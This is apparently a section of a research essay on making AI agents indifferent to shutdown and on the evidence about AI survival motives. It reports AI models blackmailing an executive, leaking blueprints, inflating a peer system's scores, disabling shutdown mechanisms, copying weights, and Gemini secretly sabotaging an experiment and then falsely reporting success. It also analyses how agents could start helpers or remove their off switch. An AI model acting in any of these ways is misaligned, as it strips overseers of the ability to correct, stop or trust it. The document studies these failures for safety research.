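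An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not be much of an improvement. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between runs of known length. Every length has some probability whatever the agent does, and its actions only change the odds. He adds a condition that he expects competent agents to meet anyway, which is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to shift the odds between them. For example, a customer with no favourite ice cream flavour has no reason to bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one. From these conditions he proves that the agent never sacrifices anything to make a longer or shorter run more likely, a property he calls Neutrality.

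The agent compares its options separately for each possible run length. In the 10-step example, if the run lasts 5 steps, it gets 5 points from leaving the switch alone and 4 from disabling it. If the run lasts 10 steps, the scores are 10 and 9. This comparison assumes that a disabled switch still has a small chance of working. Disabling the switch is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone, even though disabling it would give a higher expected score. In Thornley's own example, an agent that cares only about paperclips would raise its expected output from 1.2 to 1.8 by resisting shutdown. It still allows shutdown, because resisting would make it produce one fewer paperclip at each run length.

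Making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown is attractive mainly because it works almost regardless of what else the agent wants. Thornley offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make the agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's training method sacrifices performance, a kind of loss he calls a safety tax. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. An agent trained Thornley's way keeps choosing at random between the short run and the long one, even if the long run offers far more coins. Thornley expects agents in the wider world to do better, behaving roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this prediction.

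The training method itself is simple. The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to remember its earlier choices, and it gets less reward for a length it has already chosen often. In the $i$-th repetition, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to randomise between lengths and then perform well at whichever comes up.

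Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, a small grid of squares. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks and tested them on 200 gridworlds not seen in training. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split between two, their agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% and 64%, which surprised the researchers.

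They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice versions of the task. In 100 further prompts, the model could extend its run by influencing a human overseer. The version trained with an ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the neutral version did so 47% of the time. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, from June 2026, includes a more careful test with two larger models and 500 prompts. In each prompt, influencing the shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered the score at every run length. Training cut the average probability of influencing the shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B.

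These results are encouraging for an unusual kind of reward, because the models learned from choices with guaranteed outcomes and applied what they learned to choices with uncertain outcomes. But they were answering multiple-choice questions and had no real off switch to interfere with. A 30% chance of interfering with the off switch would also be unacceptable in any machine that could do serious harm.

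Mao raises the further worry that training of this kind might teach a system to act as if it didn't mind shutdown while it still preferred to avoid it. Thornley cares only about behaviour, so a hidden preference would matter to him only if it affected what the system did later, in situations unlike the tests. Nobody has tested for that in a capable agent. The rest of this section is about the harder question of what danger would remain if the designs worked perfectly.

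### Harm that is over before anyone reacts

Suppose the agent in the 10-step example finds a shortcut at step 3. It earns 2 extra points and does irreversible harm to something outside the agent's goal. For the compensated agent, the shortcut is worth 12 points and ordinary work is worth 10:

$$\text{shortcut} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 12 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(7+5) = 12 \qquad\qquad \text{no shortcut} = 10$$

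Thornley's agent reaches the same decision by comparing its options separately for each run length. The shortcut earns it 7 points instead of 5 in a short run and 12 instead of 10 in a long one. Both agents take the shortcut and leave the switch alone. If people switch them off at step 5, they don't resist, but the shutdown comes two steps too late.

Indifference can even make this kind of harm more likely. The threat of shutdown deters only an agent that would lose something by being shut down, and both designs remove that loss. Suppose the agent can't get at the switch, and people will certainly switch it off after step 5 if it takes the shortcut. An uncompensated agent would get 7 points from the shortcut and expects 7.5 from ordinary work, so it does the ordinary work. The compensated agent still gets 12 from the shortcut and 10 from ordinary work, so it takes the shortcut. Thornley's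 agent also ignores the threat, since it doesn't count a change in the odds of shutdown against an action.

For this route to work, the agent's goal must reward the harmful act, or not penalise it enough to deter the agent. The agent must also have the ability and access to do the harm, and the harm must be complete before people notice and act. The agent doesn't have to plan beyond the act itself, hide anything or care about what happens next.

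Most of the harm that an agent indifferent to shutdown could do is damage that leaves people in control. If an agent that manages a warehouse ruins the stock, people still run the warehouse. Harm becomes lasting loss of control if it destroys people's ability to direct events or sets off something they can't stop. An engineered pathogen would do this, and destroying the communications or institutions through which people would respond might too. In those cases people could still shut the agent down, but that would not restore their control.

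In stating the problem, Thorstad asks for agents that shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An agent can meet that condition and still cause a catastrophe if nobody makes the request in time.

### Taking resources and authority for the task

An agent may also take money, computing power or access rights because they help with its task. This reason doesn't depend on survival either. Suppose the agent normally earns 1 point a step but can spend step 1 gaining control of extra equipment, earning nothing in that step and 2 points in each later one. It would have 8 points instead of 5 after a short run of 5 steps, and 18 instead of 10 after a long run of 10, so an agent of either design takes the equipment.

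The two designs differ if the investment takes longer to bring in points. Suppose gaining control of the equipment takes the first five steps and brings in 2.5 points a step after that, for a total of 12.5. An uncompensated agent expects only 6.25 points from this plan, because people may switch it off before it earns anything, so it sticks to ordinary work, from which it expects 7.5. The compensated agent gets 12.5 points whether or not people switch it off, so it plans as though there were no switch and goes after the equipment. Thornley's agent would give up 5 points in a short run to gain 2.5 in a long one, so it declines if it weighs the two lengths equally.

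An agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down can still start taking resources from people. It only needs a goal that the resources they grant it don't fully satisfy, and a way to get more. Whether people lose control depends on whether they can recover those resources once the agent stops. If they can switch it off and take back the accounts and passwords, they have suffered damage, perhaps a great deal, but they regain control. The loss lasts only if the agent has passed its authority to someone or something that won't return it, or has set things up so that nobody else knows how to use it. An agent that complied with shutdown could still lock its operators out of their own systems if it held all the administrator passwords and had never written them down.

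### Successors and helpers

An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still build helpers that do not accept theirs. Suppose that at step 2 our agent can give up 1 point to start a second program, which will earn 1 point a step from step 6 to step 10 whether or not the agent is still running. If those points count towards the agent's goal, it gains a net 4 points whether its own run is short or long, so it starts the program under both designs. The program then keeps running after people switch the agent off, and it may not be indifferent to its own shutdown.

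According to a comment posted with the June version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley's structure doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create helpers. The agent will create them if doing so looks good enough for every possible length of time before shutdown. The comment gives two reassurances. First, exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which is difficult and easy to watch for. Second, a neutral agent won't go to extra trouble to create its helpers in secret just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice.

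Both points have some merit, but they cover only part of the problem. An agent can get help without creating a new model, by using one that somebody else has trained, scheduling an ordinary script or hiring a person. It might also keep its helpers secret for reasons unrelated to shutdown, for example because the operators would cancel them as too expensive.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that agents will build dangerous successors. The usual argument for AI risk is that people have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals may differ from theirs. Salib argues that an AI system has the same reason to fear an improved version of itself.

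He imagines an AI system that makes paper clips by bending metal and has come to value bending for its own sake. It trains a better system on exactly the same reward. The new system discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor does well on the original reward but is a disaster for its creator, which values bending. An AI system can't solve this problem by copying its real goals into its successor, because they are spread through billions of parameters that it may understand no better than people do.

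Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: recognising the danger from a successor with other goals, building a better successor, and giving that successor the right goals. He thinks they will probably gain them in that order, from easiest to hardest. An AI system would then not improve itself until it could do so safely, which would give people time to solve the same problem first.

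The restraint Salib describes doesn't depend on self-preservation. The improved system might destroy the original, but Salib says explicitly that his point is about preserving goals, not identity. An agent that wanted bent metal and was indifferent to its own shutdown would have the same reason not to build a machine that casts metal.

This restraint is fairly narrow, however. It applies to successors that are more capable and may have different goals, and gives an agent little reason to avoid creating a simple helper that it understands well. Salib adds that an agent that values only what it produces itself may not want exact copies, since they would compete with it. That depends on training. Developers encourage the opposite when they reward an agent for getting a job done, including the parts it hands to others. Salib also grants that an AI system able to align its successors could improve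 itself without fear and might gladly accept its own replacement. Indifference to shutdown helps people least in that case, because the agent they can switch off is replaced by a more powerful one that shares its goals but not necessarily its indifference.

A compliant agent's mistake can become a lasting loss of control if the agent starts a helper that keeps running somewhere people can't reach or don't know about. But if the helper defends itself, self-preservation is still involved. A strict version of the test would remove that motive from the helpers as well. People could then stop any helper they could find and reach, so this route would lead to lasting loss only through the other helpers or through harm already done. Making one agent indifferent to shutdown gives developers no guarantee about the systems it starts.

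### Protecting the goal instead of the self

Shutdown is only one way to correct a system, and often not the most useful one. People may want to keep the system running but change its goal. The agent in the 10-step example resists this just as it resists shutdown. Compensating the agent for shutdown doesn't help, because nobody is shutting it down. Blocking a possible retraining after step 5 is still worth 9 points, compared with 7.5 for allowing it.

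The compensated agent would rather be shut down than retrained, since shutdown after step 5 is worth 10. Thornley's agent also blocks the retraining, because the run lasts 10 steps either way and the agent has ordinary preferences between outcomes of the same length. Thornley acknowledges that Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to submit to modification, and he deliberately addresses only shutdown.

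Designers could extend the compensation to cover retraining. But they would have to do the same for every other kind of correction, such as a new instruction, a smaller budget, or a second system that checks the agent's work. An agent would have a reason to resist any correction they left out.

An agent may protect its goal by interfering with people's plans for other systems. Salib suggests that capable AI systems might try to stop people from building better ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. One reason he gives is that people would stop running the obsolete system, which matters only to an agent that wants to keep running, whether for its own sake or to pursue its goal. The other is that the new system might pursue a different goal. This second reason could lead an agent to sabotage research even if it didn't mind being shut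 down.

This route requires an agent whose goal extends beyond the planned correction, and who can foresee the correction and interfere with it. People first lose the ability to direct the system. They can still stop it, so if they know what is going on and can manage without it, they switch it off and start again with a better one. That is expensive, but it isn't a lasting loss of control. The more worrying case is an agent that hides its goal so that nobody sees a reason to stop it. Indifference to shutdown does not remove that motive for deception.

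### A switch that nobody looks after

An agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown also does not care whether its off switch works. If a cable to the switch comes loose and the agent would lose a tenth of a point by fixing it, neither the compensated agent nor Thornley's agent will fix it, although Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would.

The agent may also remove the switch because it gets in the way of the task. Suppose the switch comes with monitoring software that slows the agent down, and removing both gains the agent half a point. The compensated agent then gets 10.5 points instead of 10. Thornley's agent gets 5.5 instead of 5 in a short run and 10.5 instead of 10 in a long one. Both agents therefore remove the software and the switch to gain the extra half point.

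Thornley's proof allows for this case, since it rules out resistance only where resisting leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. The June experiments include a control that tests this. On 200 prompts where influencing the shutdown improved the score at every length, the trained Qwen model favoured doing it. Where it made no difference to the score at any length, the model was close to indifferent. A neutral agent is supposed to behave this way. The trained Llama model was reluctant to influence the shutdown even when doing so improved the score. The experimenters count this as overgeneralising, though someone concerned only with keeping the off switch working might prefer it.

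An agent with no hostile plan and no concern about being shut down may still neglect or remove its own off switch if it has access to the switch and gains some small advantage by doing so. People may not need the switch for years, so its failure is not itself a loss of control. The damage appears when something else goes wrong and they find that they can't stop the agent. If they can repair the switch and the agent doesn't care whether they do, they get control back. But if the agent's error does its harm before they can finish the repair, they are left with lasting damage that a working switch would have let them prevent.

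### How much accepting shutdown helps

A strong objection is that although an agent that accepts shutdown can go wrong in many ways, people can stop it, find out what happened and fix it. Most software errors are slow, visible or easy to undo, and they stay that way if the system doesn't resist correction. On this view, most of the routes above would lead to damaging accidents, and only a few could end in lasting loss of control.

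The reply is right about most errors. How far it holds depends on how fast the harm develops, how long people take to notice and stop it, and how much of it they can undo. As a rough model, suppose that harm builds up steadily over a time $T$ and stops when the agent does. People notice it after a delay $d$ and need a further time $s$ to stop the agent. They can later undo a share $r$ of the harm. The share of the possible harm that lasts is then

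$$(1-r)\times\min\left(1,\ \frac{d+s}{T}\right)$$

Accepting shutdown reduces $s$. The table compares an agent that stops at once with one that resists shutdown for another 60 days. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of harm | Time to full harm | Delay before people act | Share they can undo | Lasting harm if the agent stops at once | Lasting harm if it resists for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
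| Slow, noticed early, mostly reversible | 100 days | 5 days | 90% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Slow, noticed early, irreversible | 100 days | 5 days | 0% | 5% | 65% |
| Slow, noticed late, mostly reversible | 100 days | 80 days | 90% | 8% | 10% |
| Fast, mostly reversible | 1 hour | 5 hours | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Fast, irreversible | 1 hour | 5 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Whether the agent accepts shutdown makes a thirteenfold difference when the harm is slow and people notice it early, little difference when they notice late, and none when the harm is complete before they act. The model also overstates how much shutdown helps, because it assumes that the harm stops with the agent, whereas a pathogen or an undiscovered helper would continue to cause harm.

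The share of serious errors that do their harm before anyone can react isn't fixed either. In the earlier invented example, the system had a 10% chance of a serious error, and the chance of lasting failure was 0.5% if it didn't resist correction and 5% if it did. If people move the compliant system to work in which half of all serious errors do their harm before anyone can react, its chance of lasting failure also rises to 5%. The system still doesn't resist shutdown, but people have lost the whole benefit of that through their choice of work.

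Indifference might also shorten the delay $d$. A system that isn't trying to avoid shutdown has less reason to hide its faults, and Thornley's agent won't give up anything to hide them if the only benefit is a longer run. This could help more than the quick stop does. But indifference doesn't help if the agent hides a fault to keep people from blocking its plan or retraining it, or if nobody is looking.

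Thorstad is more optimistic and argues that a reasonably well-behaved agent wouldn't need special indifference. His example is his dog, who drops something disgusting when asked, although he would otherwise have eaten it. An agent that cares about what people want should likewise treat an urgent request to stop as a sign that something terrible may happen if it continues. That is plausible, and such an agent would probably not take the harmful shortcut at step 3 either. But its concern for people would then be keeping them safe, and indifference to shutdown would add little. The designs discussed here are meant for agents that lack that concern.

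People can change the other quantities in the formula without changing the agent's motives. Delaying large payments makes $T$ longer, and keeping backups makes $r$ larger. Requiring a person to approve any irreversible step prevents some harms, as long as that person understands the step and is free to refuse.

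## What experiments and incidents show about survival and goals as motives

We know the goals of the agents in the examples so far because somebody invented them. Nobody can look up a language model's goals in the same way. To find out what motivates a model, researchers change one feature of its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. If a model harms the people it works for only when they plan to replace it, survival is probably part of the motive. If it also harms them when its position is secure, survival can't be the whole explanation.

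### Separating the threat from the goal

A 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic built on this idea to test for what it calls agentic misalignment. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The agent could read everyone's emails and send its own without approval.

The researchers varied whether the model faced a threat and whether its goal conflicted with the company's direction. In some versions, emails revealed that the company would replace the model with a new one later that day, and in others they made clear that it would stay. To create the goal conflict, some versions instructed the model to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a more global outlook. The others gave it no such instruction.

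Each version gave the model an opportunity to do harm. In one scenario, the emails showed that the executive in charge of replacing the model was having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. In the other, the model had access to a defence contractor's confidential blueprints, and someone claiming to represent a rival firm asked for them. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone or leak anything. They ran each version 100 times per model.

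| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Espionage, with goal conflict only | Either act, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% | 0% |
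| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% | 1% (espionage) |
| Mean of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 60% | about 0% |

The last column is the control, in which the models faced no threat and no goal conflict. They behaved properly apart from a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick, so the opportunity to do harm was not enough to make them do it.

The threat-only version is harder to interpret than it looks. The emails described the new model as having exactly the same priorities and being better at the job. An agent that wanted to survive only as a means to its goal would have little reason to resist replacement, just as the agent in the 10-step example accepts shutdown when a good enough successor takes over. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 of 100 runs, which at face value looks like self-preservation as an end in itself.

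Anthropic suspects that the models' behavior came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. In their written reasoning, some models asserted that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the successor really had the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Others assumed that because they had been good for the company, their shutdown must be bad for it.

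The espionage version removes the survival motive much more thoroughly. The emails guaranteed that nobody would shut the model down or restrict it, and made clear that leaking the blueprints would not increase its influence in the company. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Anthropic concludes that agentic misalignment doesn't require self-preservation as a motive. Self-preservation could explain the leaks only if the models disbelieved the guarantee and also held the strange belief that sending secrets to a rival firm would protect them.

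The difference between the motives is clearest in GPT-4.1. It almost never blackmailed anyone when it was about to be replaced by a successor that shared its goals, but it did so in 80% of runs when the successor had opposite goals. It also leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs when its own position was secure. An agent that cared about its goal and valued survival only as a means would behave roughly this way. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit that pattern, so one account of motive is unlikely to cover every model.

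The content of the goal also matters a lot. Anthropic repeated the espionage test on Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, arranged in four opposing pairs, and again without any threat of replacement. The model leaked the documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. It leaked them in some runs under every goal. A developer who wanted to reduce leaks would have learned more from comparing these goals than from testing whether the model objected to being replaced.

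### What the rates can't tell us

The two columns in the table measure different acts, so their means, 33% for the threat alone and 60% for the goal conflict alone, don't show that goals are the stronger motive. A model may be more likely to send documents to someone who asks for them than to blackmail a man over his affair.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4 allow a fair comparison, in which the act stays the same and only one factor changes. The model leaked the blueprints in 96% of runs when it faced both a threat and a goal conflict, and in 57% without the threat. The threat therefore added 39 percentage points, but more than half of the leaks remained without it. For blackmail, removing the goal conflict lowered the rate only from 96% to 86%, although rates this close to 100% leave little room for a second motive to raise them.

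That 39-point difference is the closest these experiments come to measuring how much self-preservation adds, but it doesn't isolate that contribution. The experimenters removed the situation that would trigger self-preservation, not the motive itself. Part of the difference may also come from the goal, since in the combined version the successor would work against it. A simulated leak is also very different from a loss of control.

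The scenarios also left the models no harmless way to protect their goals. The emails implied that other employees had failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also put the important facts close together, which may have suggested to the models that they should use those facts. The results therefore describe what models do when they have no harmless option, and Anthropic reports that they preferred ethical options when they had any. At the time, it knew of no such misbehaviour in real deployments.

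Instructions reduced blackmail and espionage but did not eliminate them. When the researchers explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs and espionage from 96% to 75%. This result bears most directly on control because people normally direct a language model by telling it what to do.

It is also unclear whether the models treated the scenarios as real. In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It called the situation a test in 64.8% of runs and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. Anthropic infers that its experiments may underestimate how often models would misbehave in real deployments. That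 is possible, but the model chose the labels itself, so whatever led it to call a run real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Its stated belief also may not have guided its actions.

A critic on an AI safety forum objected instead that the study had no clear threat model. A threat model would describe a real situation, how it could expose an AI system to similar messages, and how the system's response would cause harm. The critic argued that the blackmail scenario was so peculiar that nobody could tell what real situation it corresponded to, or whether the model's response would be wrong in that situation. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* partly answers this objection. Real deployments also put models in bizarre situations, because of common prompting techniques and because of bad choices and bugs in the surrounding software. Strange inputs are therefore likely,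 but this doesn't explain how they would lead to serious harm.

The same critic then rewrote the scenario so that the company was only switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model. Only 1 of 30 runs contained clear blackmail, but the model tried to undermine the change in about half of them, often describing it as something like its own death. The critic next deleted an instruction that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model no longer talked about survival in any of 10 runs of one variant without that instruction. But deleting it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. These trials were small and informal, but they show that an apparent survival motive can depend heavily on one sentence in a prompt.

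### What later training changed

Later research at Anthropic suggests the blackmail had little to do with survival. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces it mainly to gaps in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat conversations in which the model had no tools. That training gave the model little guidance when the blackmail test put it in charge of an email account. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters tend to do in the science fiction it had learned from.

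Two results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests.

If Claude Opus 4 was role-playing an AI fighting for its life, the blackmail is poor evidence that it valued continuing to run. That would change what the developers should fix, but the executive would still have received a harmful threat.

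The training experiments also suggest that the problem was broader than self-preservation. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. With examples in which the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

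Another set of examples, in which the model advised a human user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios while using about one twenty-eighth as much data. If the misbehaviour had come from a separate wish to survive, examples of advice to other people should have had less effect on it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the average doesn't show how much each kind of misbehaviour fell.

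Training can also teach a model self-preserving behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on answers that argued for its own continued operation, citing unfinished work and the knowledge it had accumulated. They tested it in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The version trained on the most explicit first-person reasons for staying in operation showed the most self-preservation. In one scenario, it played a university help desk and kept recommending that the university keep it running, even though the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. This did not require giving the model an ambitious goal, so self-preserving behaviour in a language model need not come from the instrumental reasoning Omohundro described.

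Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed at a rate near zero, but Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. A score of zero on a test of self-preservation may mean only that the model has learned how to behave on that test.

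### Asking a model whether to replace it

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for survival motives without using blackmail. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, they asked 23 models to decide whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another. Each of the 1,000 scenarios listed test scores for both systems, and the new one scored better on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

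Every model judged each scenario twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The scores didn't change, so a model judging only on performance should have given the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model chose to keep the old system when playing the old one and to install the new system when playing the new one.

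GPT-5.2 reversed itself in this way in 61.3% of the scenarios, a fast version of Grok 4 in 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. When they played the old system, models often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, but dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. They did this most when the new system was less than 2 points better, which left some room for argument.

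To check that this wasn't ordinary caution about upgrades, the researchers also asked the models to judge as outsiders. These judgments generally matched the models' answers in the role of the new system but often differed from their answers in the role of the old one, especially for the models with the highest rates. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from the old system's resistance to replacement.

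But a model with no interest in survival could produce the same pattern by arguing for whichever side it has to represent, as a lawyer does. Because the new system has better numbers, a model representing it will usually agree with a neutral judge, while a model representing the old system usually won't. The test shows that a model's role affects its judgement, which is a problem in a system that advises on its own replacement. It can't show why, and Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measure choices under constraint rather than underlying motives.

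Their further experiments don't settle the matter. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% for one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2% to 3.2% for a version that reasons at length before answering. More reasoning generally reduced the bias, but possibly because it helped models infer the test's purpose.

When the researchers used real models' names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. An agent that only wanted to keep running would have no obvious reason to prefer a replacement from its own model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every proposed replacement, including some with worse scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect deference rather than good judgement.

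In other tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, but confusion over conflicting instructions or an effort to finish a task could explain this just as well as a survival motive.

### Resistance on behalf of others

Making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown does not change its attitude to the shutdown of others. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks in which following instructions would lead to the shutdown or loss of another AI system. For example, a model had to grade the other system's work, knowing that the system would be retired if it scored low. Nobody asked the models to protect the other system, and they knew only how their past dealings with it had gone.

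All eight models sometimes protected another AI system by inflating its scores, disabling the mechanism that would shut it down, behaving well only when they expected supervision, or copying its weights to another server. They did this more often for systems that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, but sometimes also for uncooperative ones.

In a group of agents, protecting each other from shutdown could matter as much as self-preservation. Suppose ten agents all accept their own shutdown, but each tries to prevent the shutdown of the other nine. People trying to stop the group would meet resistance every time, and removing self-preservation from all ten agents would not help. The experiments show that this motive can make an off switch fail, and a design that addresses only an agent's own survival leaves it in place. They don't show that models would keep up their resistance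 against determined people.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found the same tendency in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI had, so the behavior was evidently not specific to other AIs.

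The replication didn't establish why the models misbehaved, though it raises the possibility that they attribute too much moral standing to other agents. Simple inattention is an unlikely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification.

Newer models will also defy people over a matter of principle. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched simulated deployments for serious failures. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that would leave a model in training unable to say that it withdrew consent. After the project leader overruled the objection, Gemini secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had run successfully. When the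 leader asked direct questions, Gemini admitted that it had put its own judgement above her orders and hidden what it had done.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the intervention in 11 of them. Among the other 11 models tested, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only once. Open interference was far more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. The dispute in this scenario was about the experiment, not about whether the agent would keep running.

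In another simulation, about a founder closing his company, GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways in different runs. In one run, it helped him mislead his investors and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to himself. It had no goal of its own to protect and was doing as he asked. In another, it noticed the apparent fraud, passed information to a lawyer and warned investors not to rely on the founder's figures, even though he had told it to stop acting. It disobeyed him to protect investors, not itself. Many people would sympathise with that response, but an agent that misjudged the evidence could do the same to an honest user.

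These rates come from 20 runs per model in scenarios that the researchers chose because something went wrong in them, so they can't be used to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues infer motives from what a model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote while reasoning, and whether small changes to the scenario altered its behaviour. This approach is sensible, but the written reasoning may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

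### How reviewers grade the evidence

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on whether each one measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Three reviewers scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. A study with a single failing grade counted as "speculative" evidence, and one with mostly cautionary grades counted as weak evidence for or against the property.

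They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that AI systems preserve themselves. They give the same rating to the evidence for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. Two independent studies support that rating. The findings include cases where models progressed from gaming simple tasks to tampering with their own reward. The models seldom tampered with it, but standard countermeasures did not eliminate the behavior.

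The review rates the evidence for reward hacking and self-preservation equally, and reward hacking requires no interest in survival. This counts against any argument that self-preservation is the main danger because it has better experimental support. But the review doesn't show which of the two contributes more to loss of control. It covers only active loss of control by power-seeking systems, and only systems released up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. No study scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

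AI systems may also misbehave without being driven by survival or any other coherent goal. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to training that rewards the wrong things when tasks are hard to check. The author suspects that this training produces a collection of habits and rationalisations rather than a coherent goal. A habit of claiming success can mislead an overseer just as a plan to deceive can, and the author still expects this kind of misalignment to end in catastrophe if nobody solves it.

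### What moved the systems in real incidents

Real incidents avoid the artificial set-ups of the laboratory, but the known ones are a biased sample because they exclude any system that protected itself by hiding successfully. Known cases can therefore show that other motives are enough to cause harm, but not that self-preservation is rare.

In one of these cases, an autonomous agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. On that account, the agent's goal was to get its code accepted. The maintainer had no power to switch the agent off and had not tried to, so a survival motive does not help explain the attack. This is the closest real counterpart to the blackmail experiments,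 though the trigger was a rejected contribution rather than a planned replacement.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

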